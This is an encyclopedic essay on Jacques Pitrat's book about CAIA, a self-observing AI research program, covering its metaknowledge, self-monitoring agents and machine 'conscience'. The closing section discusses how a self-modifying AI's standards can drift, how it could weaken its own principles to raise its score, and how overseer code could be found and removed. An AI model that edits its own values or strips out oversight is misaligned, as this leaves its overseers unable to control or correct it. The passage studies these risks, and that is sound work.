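# Jacques Pitrat's "Artificial Beings: The Conscience of a Conscious Machine" (2009)

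## The book, its author and the program it studies

*Artificial Beings: The Conscience of a Conscious Machine* (2009) is a book by Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019), one of France's first researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Pitrat argues that a computer program can have working equivalents of human consciousness, by which it knows what it is doing and what it knows, and of human conscience, by which it judges what it does. He thinks neither has to copy the human kind, and both can exceed it in some ways because a program doesn't have the limits that neurons put on a brain. His main evidence is CAIA (Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle, an "artificial AI scientist"), a program he began in 1985 and was still developing when the book came out.

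Pitrat's case is unusual because he set out only to build a program that solved problems well. He reports that after some years of experiments, he found that many of the mechanisms he had added for efficiency had to do with consciousness or conscience, and he concludes that the program's performance required them. The order of events is some evidence for this, since he cannot have added the mechanisms in order to find them. But it shows at most that CAIA, as he designed it, needed them. Another program might reach the same results in another way, and Pitrat himself decided what counted as consciousness in the program he had built.

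Pitrat explains his use of verbs such as "know" and "judge" in the *Note on the Terminology*, before his first chapter. He writes that when an artificial being (his term for an AI system considered as an agent) "thinks", it processes data to produce new data that help it determine what it will do. For example, it may give up a task that is too hard, pick the next rule to run, or look for the reason for an earlier mistake. He uses human verbs because nobody could coin a new one for every such activity, and he denies that they imply any likeness to human thinking.

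Pitrat spends longest on "autonomous". People are autonomous when they decide without asking for help, and CAIA worked for more than a month at a time without any. But a traffic light also works alone for years, so he adds the condition that an autonomous agent must not be completely predictable. He argues that a program can meet this condition even though it only follows its instructions, because nobody could predict a complex program's behavior in practice. That behavior depends on the program's history and on more small operations than anyone would have time to work through. The program may also decide differently on two occasions in exactly the same situation because of what happened in between.

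The subtitle is less startling than it looks, because someone who doubts that a program could feel anything can still accept that it monitors its own run and uses the result. Pitrat says little about how consciousness feels. He writes that he never understood how anyone could exactly represent qualia (the philosophers' word for sensations such as redness), and he asks how a programmer could use the concept at all.

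### Consciousness and conscience

French uses one word, *conscience*, for both of the book's subjects, consciousness and conscience. In *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (2022), Gérard Sabah, a specialist in language processing who had also worked on machine consciousness, lists four English words for the French one. They are awakeness, awareness (of some particular thing), consciousness and conscience. He distinguishes the last two in French by adding an adjective.

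*Conscience réflexive* is the capacity to observe and analyse oneself at work. Pitrat calls this consciousness, by which he means a system's ability to observe its own activity, state and knowledge, and to use what it observes. *Conscience morale* is the capacity to tell good decisions from bad ones. In the book, a system has a conscience if it can judge its results, goals and actions as good or bad and act on the judgment. "Moral" has a broad sense here. The first judgments Pitrat mentions are those of a working scientist: whether a result is good enough to try for again, whether a problem that CAIA has just invented is interesting enough to keep, and which of the waiting tasks to begin with.

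Pitrat writes that CAIA needs consciousness to learn and to adapt to new situations, and a conscience to be autonomous, since nobody is there during a run to separate its good results from its poor ones. In a review titled *Artificial beings*, the philosopher John Sullins (2010) approved of the decision to set aside the many contradictory meanings of "consciousness" and aim for a more modest kind that a machine could attain. However, he took the book to be mainly about conscience, with consciousness as a necessary ingredient. The page counts do not really support that reading, since the table of contents of *Artificial Beings* gives 106 pages to the three chapters on consciousness and 64 to the three on conscience.

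### Knowledge about knowledge

Pitrat read the first AI papers at the end of the 1950s, while working in a computer laboratory, and began a thesis on AI in 1960. He was a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, from 1967 to 2000. He also directed the AI laboratory of the University of Paris 6 for eight years and supervised 70 theses. Baron and Grandbastien (2022), in *Introduction (EN)*, the opening article of a journal issue in his memory, note that his own thesis, on proving theorems by computer, already used metatheorems. From the early 1980s his main subject was metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, such as a rule for deciding when another rule is worth using. He spent the last 30 years of his life on CAIA, which grew out of that work.

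His reasons for wanting metaknowledge go back to his 1979 reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI. Porcheron (2022) quotes it at length in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l'IA*. Pitrat rejected Dreyfus's view that computers have limits that minds do not, but agreed that the AI methods of the time would fail. One plan was to collect experts' knowledge, but Pitrat objected that experts cannot list what they know, because much of it is unconscious and comes to mind only when they face a problem that needs it. Even if someone did collect it, a program with all of it built in would be too large to debug or change. He wanted to give the program knowledge "in bulk", as separate statements that people could add, remove or alter at will, along with knowledge about how to use them.

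Knowledge in this form is declarative, meaning that a program can read and change it and that it carries no instructions for its own use. Porcheron, who wrote his thesis under Pitrat, gives a small example. The first rule adds z to the friends of x if y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20. A second rule, in the same notation, is about rules. Under it, rule A influences rule B if A adds facts of a kind that B needs as a premise. When the program applies the second rule to the first, taking the friendship rule as both A and B, it finds that the friendship rule influences itself, because each friendship added may trigger the rule again. The program can therefore detect a possible endless loop before it first runs the friendship rule.

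Other metarules concern the order of work. One of them is that a rule with fewer premises is easier to evaluate. According to Porcheron, knowledge for discovering knowledge is much harder to write down. In his lectures, Pitrat used an example from AM and EURISKO, two programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat. When a concept involves a set, the programs' heuristic is to look at cases in which the set is very small or very large. Looking for whole numbers with very few divisors, for instance, leads to the prime numbers.

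A statement that only sits in memory does nothing, however. Basile Starynkevitch, a software engineer who proofread the book in draft, reviewed it as *Artificial Ethics*, a wrong title that came from a bookseller's database. He explains that Pitrat uses "declarative" more broadly than programmers usually do, for knowledge that can serve many purposes but must be turned into many separate pieces of procedure before it serves any of them. Metaknowledge does this conversion and, because it is also declarative, converts itself too. In CAIA's case, the output is C programs, which Sabah puts at 450,000 lines, none written by Pitrat. The important thing for the book's argument is that the original statements stay where the program can inspect them.

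### CAIA and its lives

CAIA first worked on constraint satisfaction problems, in which the solver must find values that meet a set of stated conditions. Examples include Sudoku and choosing a dinner for guests, given their tastes, the contents of the fridge and the budget. By 2009 Pitrat was adding arithmetic problems. He wrote the problems in a formal notation close to that of mathematics, which avoided the ambiguities of French or English.

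The program has five parts, or agents. Pitrat (2008), in *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist*, names three as the most important. MALICE looks for elegant solutions to constraint problems, and MONITOR watches it work. MANAGER chooses the tasks, runs experiments, invents new problems, searches for anomalies in the results, gathers the information needed to find a bug, and tries to explain why MALICE missed an elegant solution. Jean-Yves Lucas, a former member of the same research circle, describes the other two agents in *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA* (2020) and adds detail about MONITOR, which checks, for instance, whether MALICE is getting nearer to a solution or making useless deductions. ADVISOR tests whether MANAGER is choosing interesting tasks. ZEUS interrupts at intervals to check on the other four agents and restarts MANAGER if necessary.

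Lucas follows one problem through this system, which is to place the numbers 1 to 27 in a cube of 27 cells so that every plane of nine cells has the same sum. MANAGER first looks for symmetries, meaning ways of swapping the cells that leave the conditions unchanged. It turns this search into a separate constraint problem and passes it to MALICE, which finds 47 symmetries. Fourteen added constraints are then enough to stop MALICE from wasting time on mirror images of the same arrangement. MALICE also uses the symmetries to extend its results. Once it has worked out that one line of three cells through the centre must add up to 42, it can apply the same result to two other lines.

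MANAGER also misses a symmetry: replacing every number V in a solution with 28 − V gives another solution, because the nine numbers in each plane add up to 126, and 9 × 28 − 126 = 126. It misses this partly because it analyzes the problem as first stated, before the common sum of 126 has been worked out. The example shows how ordinary the book's "self-observation" can be, with one part of a program treating another part's work as a problem and handling it well or badly.

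Pitrat called a long run of CAIA a life. The program had several, each lasting more than 3 million seconds, or about five weeks, on an ordinary PC with 512 MB of memory. During a life he did not intervene or even look. CAIA created methods, solved problems with them, made up new problems and ran experiments to see whether other methods would do better. When a bug caught it in a loop, it broke the loop and found the faulty instructions. Pitrat would stop it after a month or so, because by then he had more possible improvements than he could use.

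Pitrat still interpreted CAIA's analyses of its experiments, corrected the wrong instructions it located, and decided when to make a new version and what to change in it. The autonomy described in the *Note on the Terminology* is therefore real but lasts for only one life. Between lives, a human scientist read the results and set the direction, which is arguably the more difficult part of research.

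Nearly everything known about these lives comes from Pitrat himself. He defends relying on his own program by saying that only its author can accurately describe a system of several hundred thousand instructions. For this reason, he says less than he would like about EURISKO, which he thought one of the most impressive systems with such capacities. By the same reasoning, anyone else would have difficulty checking what he says about CAIA.

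### The bootstrap

The work between lives followed a plan that Pitrat called the bootstrap, which was to build each version of a system with the help of the version before. Programmers have long done this with compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. If a programmer writes the first compiler for a language in the language itself, nothing exists yet that can run it. In Porcheron's account, the programmer therefore starts by writing a compiler for a small part of the language in machine code, then uses that small part to write a compiler for a larger part, and runs the first compiler on the second. This produces a working compiler for the larger part. The programmer repeats the last two steps until the compiler covers the whole language.

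Pitrat used each version of CAIA to help build the next. A better version gives more help with its successor, so either the steps grow larger or the human does less. By 2009 CAIA had reached about version 1,500, an average of more than one new version a week since 1985. That is an impressive record of persistence, but it doesn't measure how much CAIA contributed to each step.

Porcheron's 1990 thesis tested the principle on a small scale. He wrote 500 metarules for compiling rules, and they did well on an industrial rule base. Pitrat then told him to apply them to themselves. Porcheron used the metarules to compile about 40 of them. The compiled metarules ran clearly faster than they did on a standard rule-running program, and slightly faster than the starting version, in which he had fixed the order of execution by hand. The system had improved itself, but only by doing the same job faster.

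Pitrat chose this indirect approach because he was struck by how slowly AI was advancing. He was sure that programs more intelligent than people were possible, but had come to doubt that people could build them unaided. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting, gathering and raising children, and its usefulness for mathematics is a by-product. Working memory holds about seven items, so nobody can follow a sentence that begins "the mouse that the cat that the dog…" and ends with four verbs in a row. People cannot inspect their neurons or add a few billion new ones for a new subject, whereas a program can add modules to itself. Sabah records a more mischievous version of the complaint, that AI researchers are too intelligent and not lazy enough, so they do too much of the work their systems should do.

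People who are not clever enough to build an AI may not be clever enough to build the helper either. Pitrat seems to have accepted this. According to Sabah, he held that AI can overtake human intelligence only if human intelligence is sufficient to start a bootstrap, and Porcheron remembers him insisting that it was extremely hard to find the smallest stock of metaknowledge that would start one. He took encouragement from hardware, since engineers designed the first computers without computers but could not conceivably design today's that way. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a compiler writer knows from the start what the finished language will be and Pitrat had no such target. He names this as the main drawback of his approach. CAIA could do things that no human scientist does, but with nobody to imitate, it was difficult to say what those things should be.

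The book has ten chapters. Pitrat first introduces CAIA, then discusses the meanings of consciousness and conscience and what "itself" can mean for a program, which is easy to copy and alter. Chapters 4 to 6 cover consciousness, and chapters 7 to 9 cover conscience. The short tenth chapter discusses CAIA's future and is followed by two technical appendices.

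## How the program observes itself, and how that differs from human introspection

Before a program can observe itself, its author has to decide what "itself" means, because a program exists in two forms. Pitrat distinguishes the program, a sequence of instructions stored with its data, from the process, which is one execution of that program. When someone starts the program, the operating system (Linux, in CAIA's case) creates the process and gives it an area of memory to work in. Pitrat discusses the passive and active versions of an individual in chapter 3.

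The program's stored text shows everything it could do and doesn't change while someone reads it, but it doesn't show what the program is doing now. A loop may look harmless in the text yet run forever on certain data, and only the history of the running process would reveal this. Sabah makes a similar distinction within CAIA's knowledge, between the passive declarative statements and the active C programs that CAIA makes from them. People have no passive version of their knowledge to examine, since nobody can lay out their own memory and read through it.

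It is also unclear how much of the machine counts as CAIA. Sullins points out that a person has one body and access to one mind, whereas an artificial agent may consist of many subsystems with different goals. Here Pitrat drew on the "Society of Mind" of the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who describes the mind as a huge collection of very simple agents. CAIA has only five agents, and its self-observation is mostly one agent observing another, which counts as self-observation only if the "self" is all five together. Lucas notes, for example, that MANAGER always requests work from MALICE through MONITOR.

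### Six aspects of consciousness

In chapter 4, Pitrat divides consciousness into six aspects, worded to apply to both people and programs. Sabah and Lucas describe mechanisms in CAIA that correspond to most of them.

| Aspect | Nearest counterpart in CAIA |
|---|---|
| Being in an active state | The process is running, and ZEUS can restart MANAGER if necessary |
| Knowing what one is doing | CAIA keeps a list of the functions in progress, and MONITOR follows MALICE's work |
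| Examining one's internal state | A module that stops can find out what state it is in |
| Knowing what one knows | CAIA can read the knowledge it holds as statements |
| Having a model of oneself | CAIA has information on when each of its methods is useful |
| Knowing that one differs from other individuals | CAIA's memory holds representations of itself, of others and of the world |

The last two matches are weak. CAIA's information about its methods covers what each one is for, which is much less than a person's idea of their own habits and failings. Sabah mentions the representations of others only in passing, and CAIA had little need for them because it did not interact with other scientists.

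### Five ways to watch a program

Five of the self-observation methods named in Chapter 6 are ordinary techniques that programmers also use to find errors or to learn why a program is slow. Their general strengths and drawbacks are therefore well known, however they were implemented in CAIA.

The most thorough method is to interpret the program. A computer normally runs a compiled program directly. An interpreter is a second program that reads the original program one instruction at a time and carries out each instruction. After each instruction, it can record what happened or stop the program. Every step can be observed this way, but an interpreted program commonly runs ten or more times slower than a compiled one. That is acceptable for a short piece of suspicious work but not for a search through billions of cases.

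Adding supplementary orders takes less computing time. These are extra instructions that, for example, count the passes through a loop or note when a function begins and ends, while the rest of the program runs at full speed. However, they record only what someone thought of beforehand. CAIA was well placed to use this method because it wrote its own C code and could include the extra instructions as it went. Sabah says that it managed a simple stack of function calls. Such a stack lists the functions that have started but not finished, in the order they were called, so it shows both what the program is doing and which larger task that belongs to.

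With timed interruptions, a clock halts the program at intervals so that another routine can examine it. The routine can miss anything that happens between two halts, but the method uses little computing time and works even when the program is stuck, since an endless loop cannot stop the clock. Lucas says that an interruption mechanism calls ZEUS, the agent that checks on the other four. If ZEUS had to wait its turn, the fault it was meant to find might keep it from ever running.

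The operating system also interrupts programs. In Pitrat's example, a process tries to use memory outside its own area, so the computer rejects the instruction and the process receives a message. Many programs stop at that point, but a programmer can include instructions for handling the message. This method adds almost no overhead until something goes wrong, and then it identifies the instruction that failed. However, the cause may lie much earlier, and many mistakes trigger no message. An incorrect sum, for example, doesn't violate any operating system rule. Pitrat reports that no bug ever stopped CAIA during its lives, which suggests that it could recover from such faults.

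Finally, a program can read its own state, such as the current values of its variables, and its own knowledge. It can read its knowledge even before a run, as Porcheron's metarule did when it detected a possible loop in the friendship rule. Reading takes time, and the knowledge has to be in a readable form. CAIA's conditional rules are clearly better to read than its C code, since there are far fewer rules than lines of C. Sabah counts 10,000 rules in the slides of a 2020 talk.

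According to Sabah, stopping does CAIA no harm. A module can stop and later continue exactly where it was, while a person who answers the telephone in the middle of a calculation may have to start again.

### What self-observation is for

In chapter 5, Pitrat distinguishes the uses of auto-observation during a task from those after it. During a task, a program can abandon a bad approach if it can measure its progress. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, describes one such measure from Jean-Louis Laurière, whose solver ALICE strongly influenced MALICE. A constraint solver starts with a set of possible values for each unknown and uses the conditions to eliminate some of them. Laurière measured how much the sets shrank after each choice. The solver continued reasoning as long as they shrank well, then wrote a special program to try the remaining values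 one by one when they no longer did. MALICE can work in much the same way, and MONITOR decides, for example, which unknown to try next and whether the current deductions are worth the time they take.

Loops are harder to deal with, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). In *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, the slides of a talk in Pitrat's memory, Starynkevitch (2020) reports Pitrat's view that such results limit people too and don't matter in practice. That seems right for CAIA's purposes. A program can stop a run that has gone on too long with too little result, if its author accepts that it will sometimes stop a run that was about to finish.

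Sabah also writes that CAIA could modify itself during a run and use the changes immediately. He probably means that it created and compiled new programs, which his slides list under the same heading. Pitrat still had to correct the faulty instructions that CAIA located.

While it works, CAIA can keep a trace, a record of what it does and why, from which it can later produce an explanation. Quinqueton gives an example from Pitrat's 2019 blog, a problem attributed to the writer Antoine de Saint-Exupéry: find positive whole numbers A, B, C and P, with P prime, such that A × B = 311,850 × P and A² + B² = C². CAIA first found that A and B are interchangeable, and added the condition B ≤ A to avoid finding every solution twice.

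CAIA numbers its conditions as it goes. The problem's own conditions are 1 to 3, and B ≤ A is number 4. The next one in the explanation is number 22, which splits the problem into three cases: A and B are both even, only A is even, or only B is even. CAIA left out the 17 conditions in between because the solution didn't need them.

The rest of the explanation shows that A × B is a multiple of 4. This is clear if A and B are both even. If only one is even, CAIA uses the fact that every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The square of the even number is then a multiple of 8, so the even number is a multiple of 4, and so is A × B. Since 311,850 is not a multiple of 4, P must be even, which means it is 2, the only even prime. That gives A × B = 623,700. CAIA checks the 90 possible pairs and finds two for which A² + B² is a perfect square: 825 and 756, and 1,155 and 540.

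This explanation shows that the answer is right, but not why anyone would think of looking at odd and even numbers. A meta-explanation, which Sabah defines as the sequence of metaknowledge that selected the knowledge used in a run, would show why. It covers the useless steps that CAIA avoided as well as the useful ones it took. For the Saint-Exupéry problem, it would include whatever rules led CAIA to split the cases by parity. A meta-explanation helps with learning because it identifies the rule behind a choice that turns out badly.

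The mathematicians' proof of the same result is shorter and needs no backtracking. But it begins by setting a fraction M/N equal to (C − A)/B, and later introduces another number, D. Pitrat thought CAIA's solution was clearer. A reader can check every line of the human proof and still wonder how anybody thought of it, and even its inventor may not know how the idea came about.

### An equation with no solution

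CAIA also uses knowledge about itself to choose between methods. It considers different ways to make progress as well as different values for the unknowns, and Sabah calls this search over methods meta-combinatorics. Each method has triggers that indicate when it may be relevant, conditions that rule it out, and priorities that determine how urgent it is. CAIA needs a further level of knowledge to reason about this information. According to the Académie des technologies' *Vers une technologie de la conscience ?* (2013), by a working group that Sabah co-chaired, the levels do not continue forever because the top one is general enough to need nothing above it.

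Sabah's example is to find all positive whole numbers m and n below 10¹⁸ such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034.

The crudest program would try every n up to 10¹⁸, which would take more than 30 years at a billion trials a second. But 3n² cannot exceed the right-hand side, so n is at most about 5.2 × 10⁸. An ordinary PC could search up to that limit in seconds.

CAIA needs no search. The right-hand side and 4m are both even, so 3n² must be even, which means n² and therefore n are even. The square of an even number is a multiple of 4, so the whole left-hand side is a multiple of 4. The right-hand side ends in 34, so it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the equation has no solution.

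This saves only seconds over a sensible search, and Sabah accepts that meta-combinatorics sometimes saves no time or even takes longer. The bigger gain is that the argument also covers all whole numbers, positive or negative, where a search would never end. It is also only a few lines long, whereas the only justification from a search would be half a billion failed trials.

The example is weaker evidence for the value of self-observation, because a solver with a fixed instruction to check remainders before searching would find the same proof without observing itself. Self-observation matters when a program has many such methods, must choose between them, and must explain its choice afterwards.

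### The comparison with people

Pitrat considers machine consciousness superior mainly because a program has better access to its own reasoning. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, which leaves little room for watching themselves reason, and they cannot later restore the situation exactly as it was. Sabah adds that people know which line of reasoning they followed but not why it occurred to them, because that part was unconscious. This was a practical problem for Pitrat, who could not copy how human scientists work because their most interesting processes are hidden even from themselves.

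People also have trouble using what they do know. Pitrat knew that cars drive on the left in Britain, but for his first few days there this knowledge wasn't always available when he crossed a street, and when he went home he needed almost as long to change back. In a program, swapping "left" and "right" is enough.

But a machine's access to itself is also limited. Sabah's slides include the claim that CAIA can make everything "conscious", which can only be true of any single step, not of all steps together. In a life of 3 million seconds, at more than a billion instructions a second, the computer executed over 3 × 10¹⁵ instructions. Its 512 MB of memory could hold roughly one byte per six million instructions. A disk would hold more, but still far from everything. CAIA therefore had to be selective, as people do, and Pitrat devotes a section of chapter 6 to attention.

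Pitrat devotes part of chapter 4 to the limits of consciousness in artificial beings. Elsewhere, he acknowledges that computers have less of an advantage where the brain processes a lot of data in parallel, as when it perceives a picture. He also says he left some human capacities out of CAIA because its current tasks didn't seem to need them.

The software CAIA depends on also limits how much it can observe itself. Starynkevitch quotes Pitrat as saying in the book that a black box, a component whose inner workings are hidden, is "the opposite of consciousness". He also quotes Pitrat's admission that CAIA relied on two programs it had not written, Linux and the C compiler GCC.

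Pitrat told Starynkevitch that CAIA didn't depend much on the compiler GCC because it used only a small part of the C language. Starynkevitch checked and found that compiling CAIA's code used about 80% of GCC's optimization passes, the stages that rewrite code to make it faster. By his count, CAIA has about 506,000 lines, while one version of GCC has 5.6 million and one version of the Linux kernel has 15.9 million. So CAIA could inspect the C code it had written, but GCC, a much larger program that it had not written, produced the instructions the processor ran. People are in a somewhat similar position with their neurons, except that anyone can read the source code of GCC and Linux, and a later CAIA could perhaps have studied it.

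### The objection from felt experience

None of these abilities shows that CAIA felt anything. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. As the Académie des technologies summarizes him, the easy problems include how we take in information, report on our mental states and pay attention. CAIA's auto-observation involves only the easy problems. The hard problem is why any of these functions comes with a subjective feeling, and Chalmers thinks it would remain even if someone explained all the functions.

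Pitrat replies that nobody has defined qualia well enough to program them. Philosophers disagree about what the word means and what properties qualia have, and those who try to be precise each give a different definition. To understand any hypothesis about the brain, Pitrat needed to see how a program could implement it. When he read the older books on consciousness, he could think of a dozen ways to implement each idea and couldn't tell which one the author had in mind.

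This is a sensible rule for an engineer, but it doesn't answer Chalmers. People felt pain long before anyone tried to define it, and the lack of a good definition doesn't mean there is nothing to explain. A critic can add that Pitrat assumes the disputed point in his test, since nobody should expect to find a program for feeling if feeling is more than information processing. Pitrat could side with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work he admired and who denies that a hard problem remains once the functions are explained. But he would then need Dennett's arguments, because CAIA's success at solving problems cannot settle the matter.

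Someone who accepts Pitrat's definition can still ask how much self-observation consciousness requires. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird compared consciousness to an operating system with a model of itself, which sets priorities among waiting processes and handles interruptions. The Académie's working group found this idea extraordinary, since operating systems had been in use for fifty years without showing any sign of consciousness. MONITOR and ZEUS do rather similar work. Pitrat could reply that an ordinary operating system doesn't analyze its own knowledge or explain its choices. That is a real difference, but it makes consciousness a matter of degree, so calling CAIA "conscious" becomes a much less striking claim.

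### Introspection in language models

Language models do not store their knowledge declaratively. It is spread over billions of numbers, and a model cannot look up the rule it has just applied. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Yet when they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer was the school method of carrying the one. People, too, cannot observe most of the processes behind their own answers, according to Pitrat.

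Another experiment found that a language model had some real access to its internal state. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey identified the internal pattern that goes with a particular concept, inserted it into a model's processing, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and what the thought was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 answered correctly about 20% of the time. The conversation gave no clue to the concept, so a correct answer had to depend on the model's internal state. CAIA's call stack is far more reliable, but Pitrat designed CAIA to have such a record, and nobody had designed Claude to detect inserted thoughts.

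## How the program judges its own conduct

A program has little need to judge its own work when a user picks the problem, looks at the answer and decides what to do next. CAIA had nobody to do this for more than a month at a time. It also made up problems of its own, so it could never run out of work. If each finished task led to two new ones, the list of waiting tasks would keep growing. Some part of the program had to decide what was worth doing, which is why Pitrat thinks an autonomous system needs a conscience.

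Less ambitious programs also make judgments, but CAIA judged its problems and methods as well as its answers. Quinqueton remembers that Pitrat based his 1974–75 course on a chess program, which he used to explain minimax search. In this method, a program scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best one, assuming that the opponent also plays well. A chess program compares only moves and never considers whether the game is worth playing, which is a reason to think that CAIA's conscience was more than scoring under a grander name.

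### One round of work

A round begins when MANAGER invents a problem and CAIA has to decide whether to keep it. For example, a program could change the cube problem, in which every plane of nine cells must have the same sum, to require the same product instead. The products of three parallel planes could never be equal, because 23 would lie in only one of them and no other number up to 27 is a multiple of 23. That proof takes one line, and a program that kept every such variation would soon have a long list of problems from which it learned almost nothing.

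CAIA adds the problems worth keeping to its waiting tasks and begins with "the most important and the easiest", as Pitrat puts it. Often no task is both. Porcheron's sample metarules show the same conflict. One treats rules with fewer premises as easier, and another treats rules with fewer conclusions as less interesting. If rule A has two premises and one conclusion, and rule B has five premises and four conclusions, then A is easier and B is more interesting, so the program needs a further principle to decide which to try first.

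The order of tasks matters a lot when the list never ends, because CAIA will never do the tasks it keeps putting off. A strong preference for easy tasks would be especially risky, since a program that invents its own problems can always create more easy ones. That is a good reason to have a separate agent, ADVISOR, check MANAGER's choices.

MALICE then solves the chosen problem, and Quinqueton lists three ways it can do so. It can reason to a solution with very little trial and error, write and run a program that simply tries the possibilities, or reason first and then search what is left. CAIA can therefore compare several solutions to the same problem. It looks for elegant ones, which here seems to mean solutions with few branches to explore.

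However, elegance is hard to reduce to a number, such as a count of steps. Quinqueton gives an example that he believes came from Pitrat's lectures, a proof that a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C also has two equal sides. The usual proof draws a line from A at right angles to BC and shows that the two halves match. A computer found a proof that needs no extra line and compares the triangle with its own mirror image, ACB. The side BC is the same length in both and the angles at its ends are equal, so the triangles match and AB equals AC. This proof has fewer steps, but Quinqueton thinks it takes more imagination to follow. In the Saint-Exupéry problem, Pitrat preferred CAIA's longer solution because it was clearer.

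CAIA judges whether a result is good or poor so that it can try to repeat or avoid it later. It also runs experiments to see whether another method would have done better. CAIA could find that one method had beaten another, but Pitrat, who called himself the "leader" of the bootstrap, still decided what this meant for the next CAIA. In his 2008 report, he also judged the results of one life against those of human AI scientists.

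### Good research and good behavior

Almost all of these judgments are about the quality of research and have little to do with right and wrong towards others. In chapter 8, Pitrat lists two uses of a conscience, to help solve problems and to help an artificial being manage its life. CAIA also had few opportunities to treat anyone badly. Pitrat notes that it did not publish papers, apply for grants or supervise junior researchers. Those are the parts of a scientist's job where honesty and fairness to colleagues matter most.

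Sullins writes that conscience and ethics are about finding the right relationship between one's own interests and those of others. By that standard, CAIA's conscience was hardly ethical. Yet he thinks this kind of conscience could lead to ethics, because a system that observes itself as a whole can set its own goals, which may lead it to evaluate itself and eventually to develop an artificial morality. That last step needs something more, though, since a program could become an excellent judge of which problems are interesting without learning anything about whom its work might hurt.

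Pitrat would probably reply by pointing to what conscience does for people. He writes that societies survive only because their members' consciences push them towards useful acts and forbid acts that endanger the society. On this view, a conscience is a mechanism for choosing useful actions and blocking harmful ones, and CAIA had a simple version suited to a scientist working alone. The word "conscience" is therefore defensible, but CAIA's success shows very little about whether the mechanism would work in a machine that deals with people.

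### Implicit and explicit principles

In chapter 8, Pitrat distinguishes explicit principles, which are statements the program can read, from implicit principles, which are part of how the program works but aren't stated anywhere it can read.

The interruptions that call ZEUS, the agent that checks on the other four, serve an implicit principle that CAIA should not stay stuck. They work whether or not anyone has written that principle down. Sabah suggests a principle that a programmer could easily make explicit: a program should not permanently delete something that took a lot of work to create and has long proved effective. A program that can read this statement can cite it in an explanation, weigh it against a shortage of memory, or detect that it conflicts with another principle.

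Implicit principles are faster and harder to evade, because the program doesn't have to look them up or decide whether they apply. But it cannot explain them, and when one gives a bad result, somebody has to find the code responsible. Pitrat generally preferred to make things explicit. In a 1986 lecture that Quinqueton attended, he described how to gradually replace the instructions of a rule-running program with declarative knowledge. He suggested measuring progress by a "half-life", the time it takes to halve the number of remaining instructions. Repeated halving never quite eliminates them. The same must be true of a conscience, because even if a programmer states every principle explicitly, something in the program still has to make it consult them.

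Sabah adds that a conscience deals only with rules of conduct that one can break, not with inescapable laws. An implicit principle that the program cannot violate is closer to such a law. It may make the program safer, but the program uses no judgment in complying.

### Asimov's laws

Chapter 7 discusses the best-known attempt at moral rules for machines, the laws that science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots. The first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second says that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third that it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a "zeroth" law, which puts the safety of humanity as a whole above the other three. Sullins points out that Asimov made the laws flawed on purpose because he needed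 their paradoxes for his plots.

Pitrat spends about a page on the laws themselves and seven on how to implement moral laws, which is where much of the difficulty lies. Porcheron's friendship rule applies only if a person is over 20, and a program can check this by reading a number. To apply Asimov's first law, a program has to predict what its action will do and decide which of the effects count as harm. The words "through inaction" make this far harder, because the program must also consider everything it could be doing instead. A one-sentence law may therefore require an enormous amount of knowledge, and many of the mistakes are likely to be in that knowledge.

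According to Sullins, Pitrat objects that the laws are inflexible. Nobody can program a complete set of moral rules in advance, so people should give a machine limited guidelines and the ability to learn and edit its rules as needed. Sullins describes the result as a conscience.

### Who may change the values

Sabah agrees that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous program will do, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that it needs very strong control. He wants a robust module to watch over the whole system and act as a kind of conscience. It would uphold certain untouchable values, along with general principles that delay or forbid dangerous operations. Human values change over time and between cultures, and they differ for the individual, the group and humanity. Sabah says that a machine's values are fixed, and that keeping them fixed and out of the machine's reach is highly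 desirable. He writes this in an article about Pitrat's ideas, but doesn't attribute it to Pitrat.

The main danger of letting a program edit its own rules is that its standards can drift. A program can detect a bad method because the method fails to solve problems, but a bad standard is harder to catch because it determines what the program counts as failure. Suppose a program may edit its principle against deleting useful knowledge, and it judges each edit by how many problems it then solves in a day. Weakening the principle slightly frees memory, so the score goes up. The same reasoning then supports weakening it again, and the loss may not show until the program needs something it has deleted.

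Small errors could accumulate through the bootstrap. If each version misjudged one in a thousand of the cases the previous version judged correctly, and nobody corrected the errors, the 1,500th version would judge about 22% of the original cases correctly (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). Pitrat reduced this risk in CAIA by examining its behavior between lives. But he hoped that artificial beings would eventually improve themselves without human help, which would remove that check.

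Fixed values have the opposite weakness. Sabah himself notes that Asimov kept finding situations in which his laws of robotics failed, which suggests that no fixed set of laws can anticipate every circumstance. A principle's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. If the supervising module protects knowledge that has "long proved effective", and the program measures effectiveness, then changing how it does so changes what the module protects. In the slides of his 2020 talk, Sabah calls for robust supervision and puts a question mark after "validation and control".

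It is also difficult to put values out of reach of a program like CAIA, which writes its own C code. Garrett Fox, a reader who commented on Starynkevitch's review, pointed out that someone can find and remove special overseer code, while the AI may forget, twist or ignore rules that are a subtler part of the system. An operating system stops a process from writing outside its own memory, whatever the process has learned. Putting the values behind a similar barrier could partly solve the problem. Sabah wants the machine to have no access to its values, but preventing it from changing them would be enough. It could then still read them and use them to explain its decisions.

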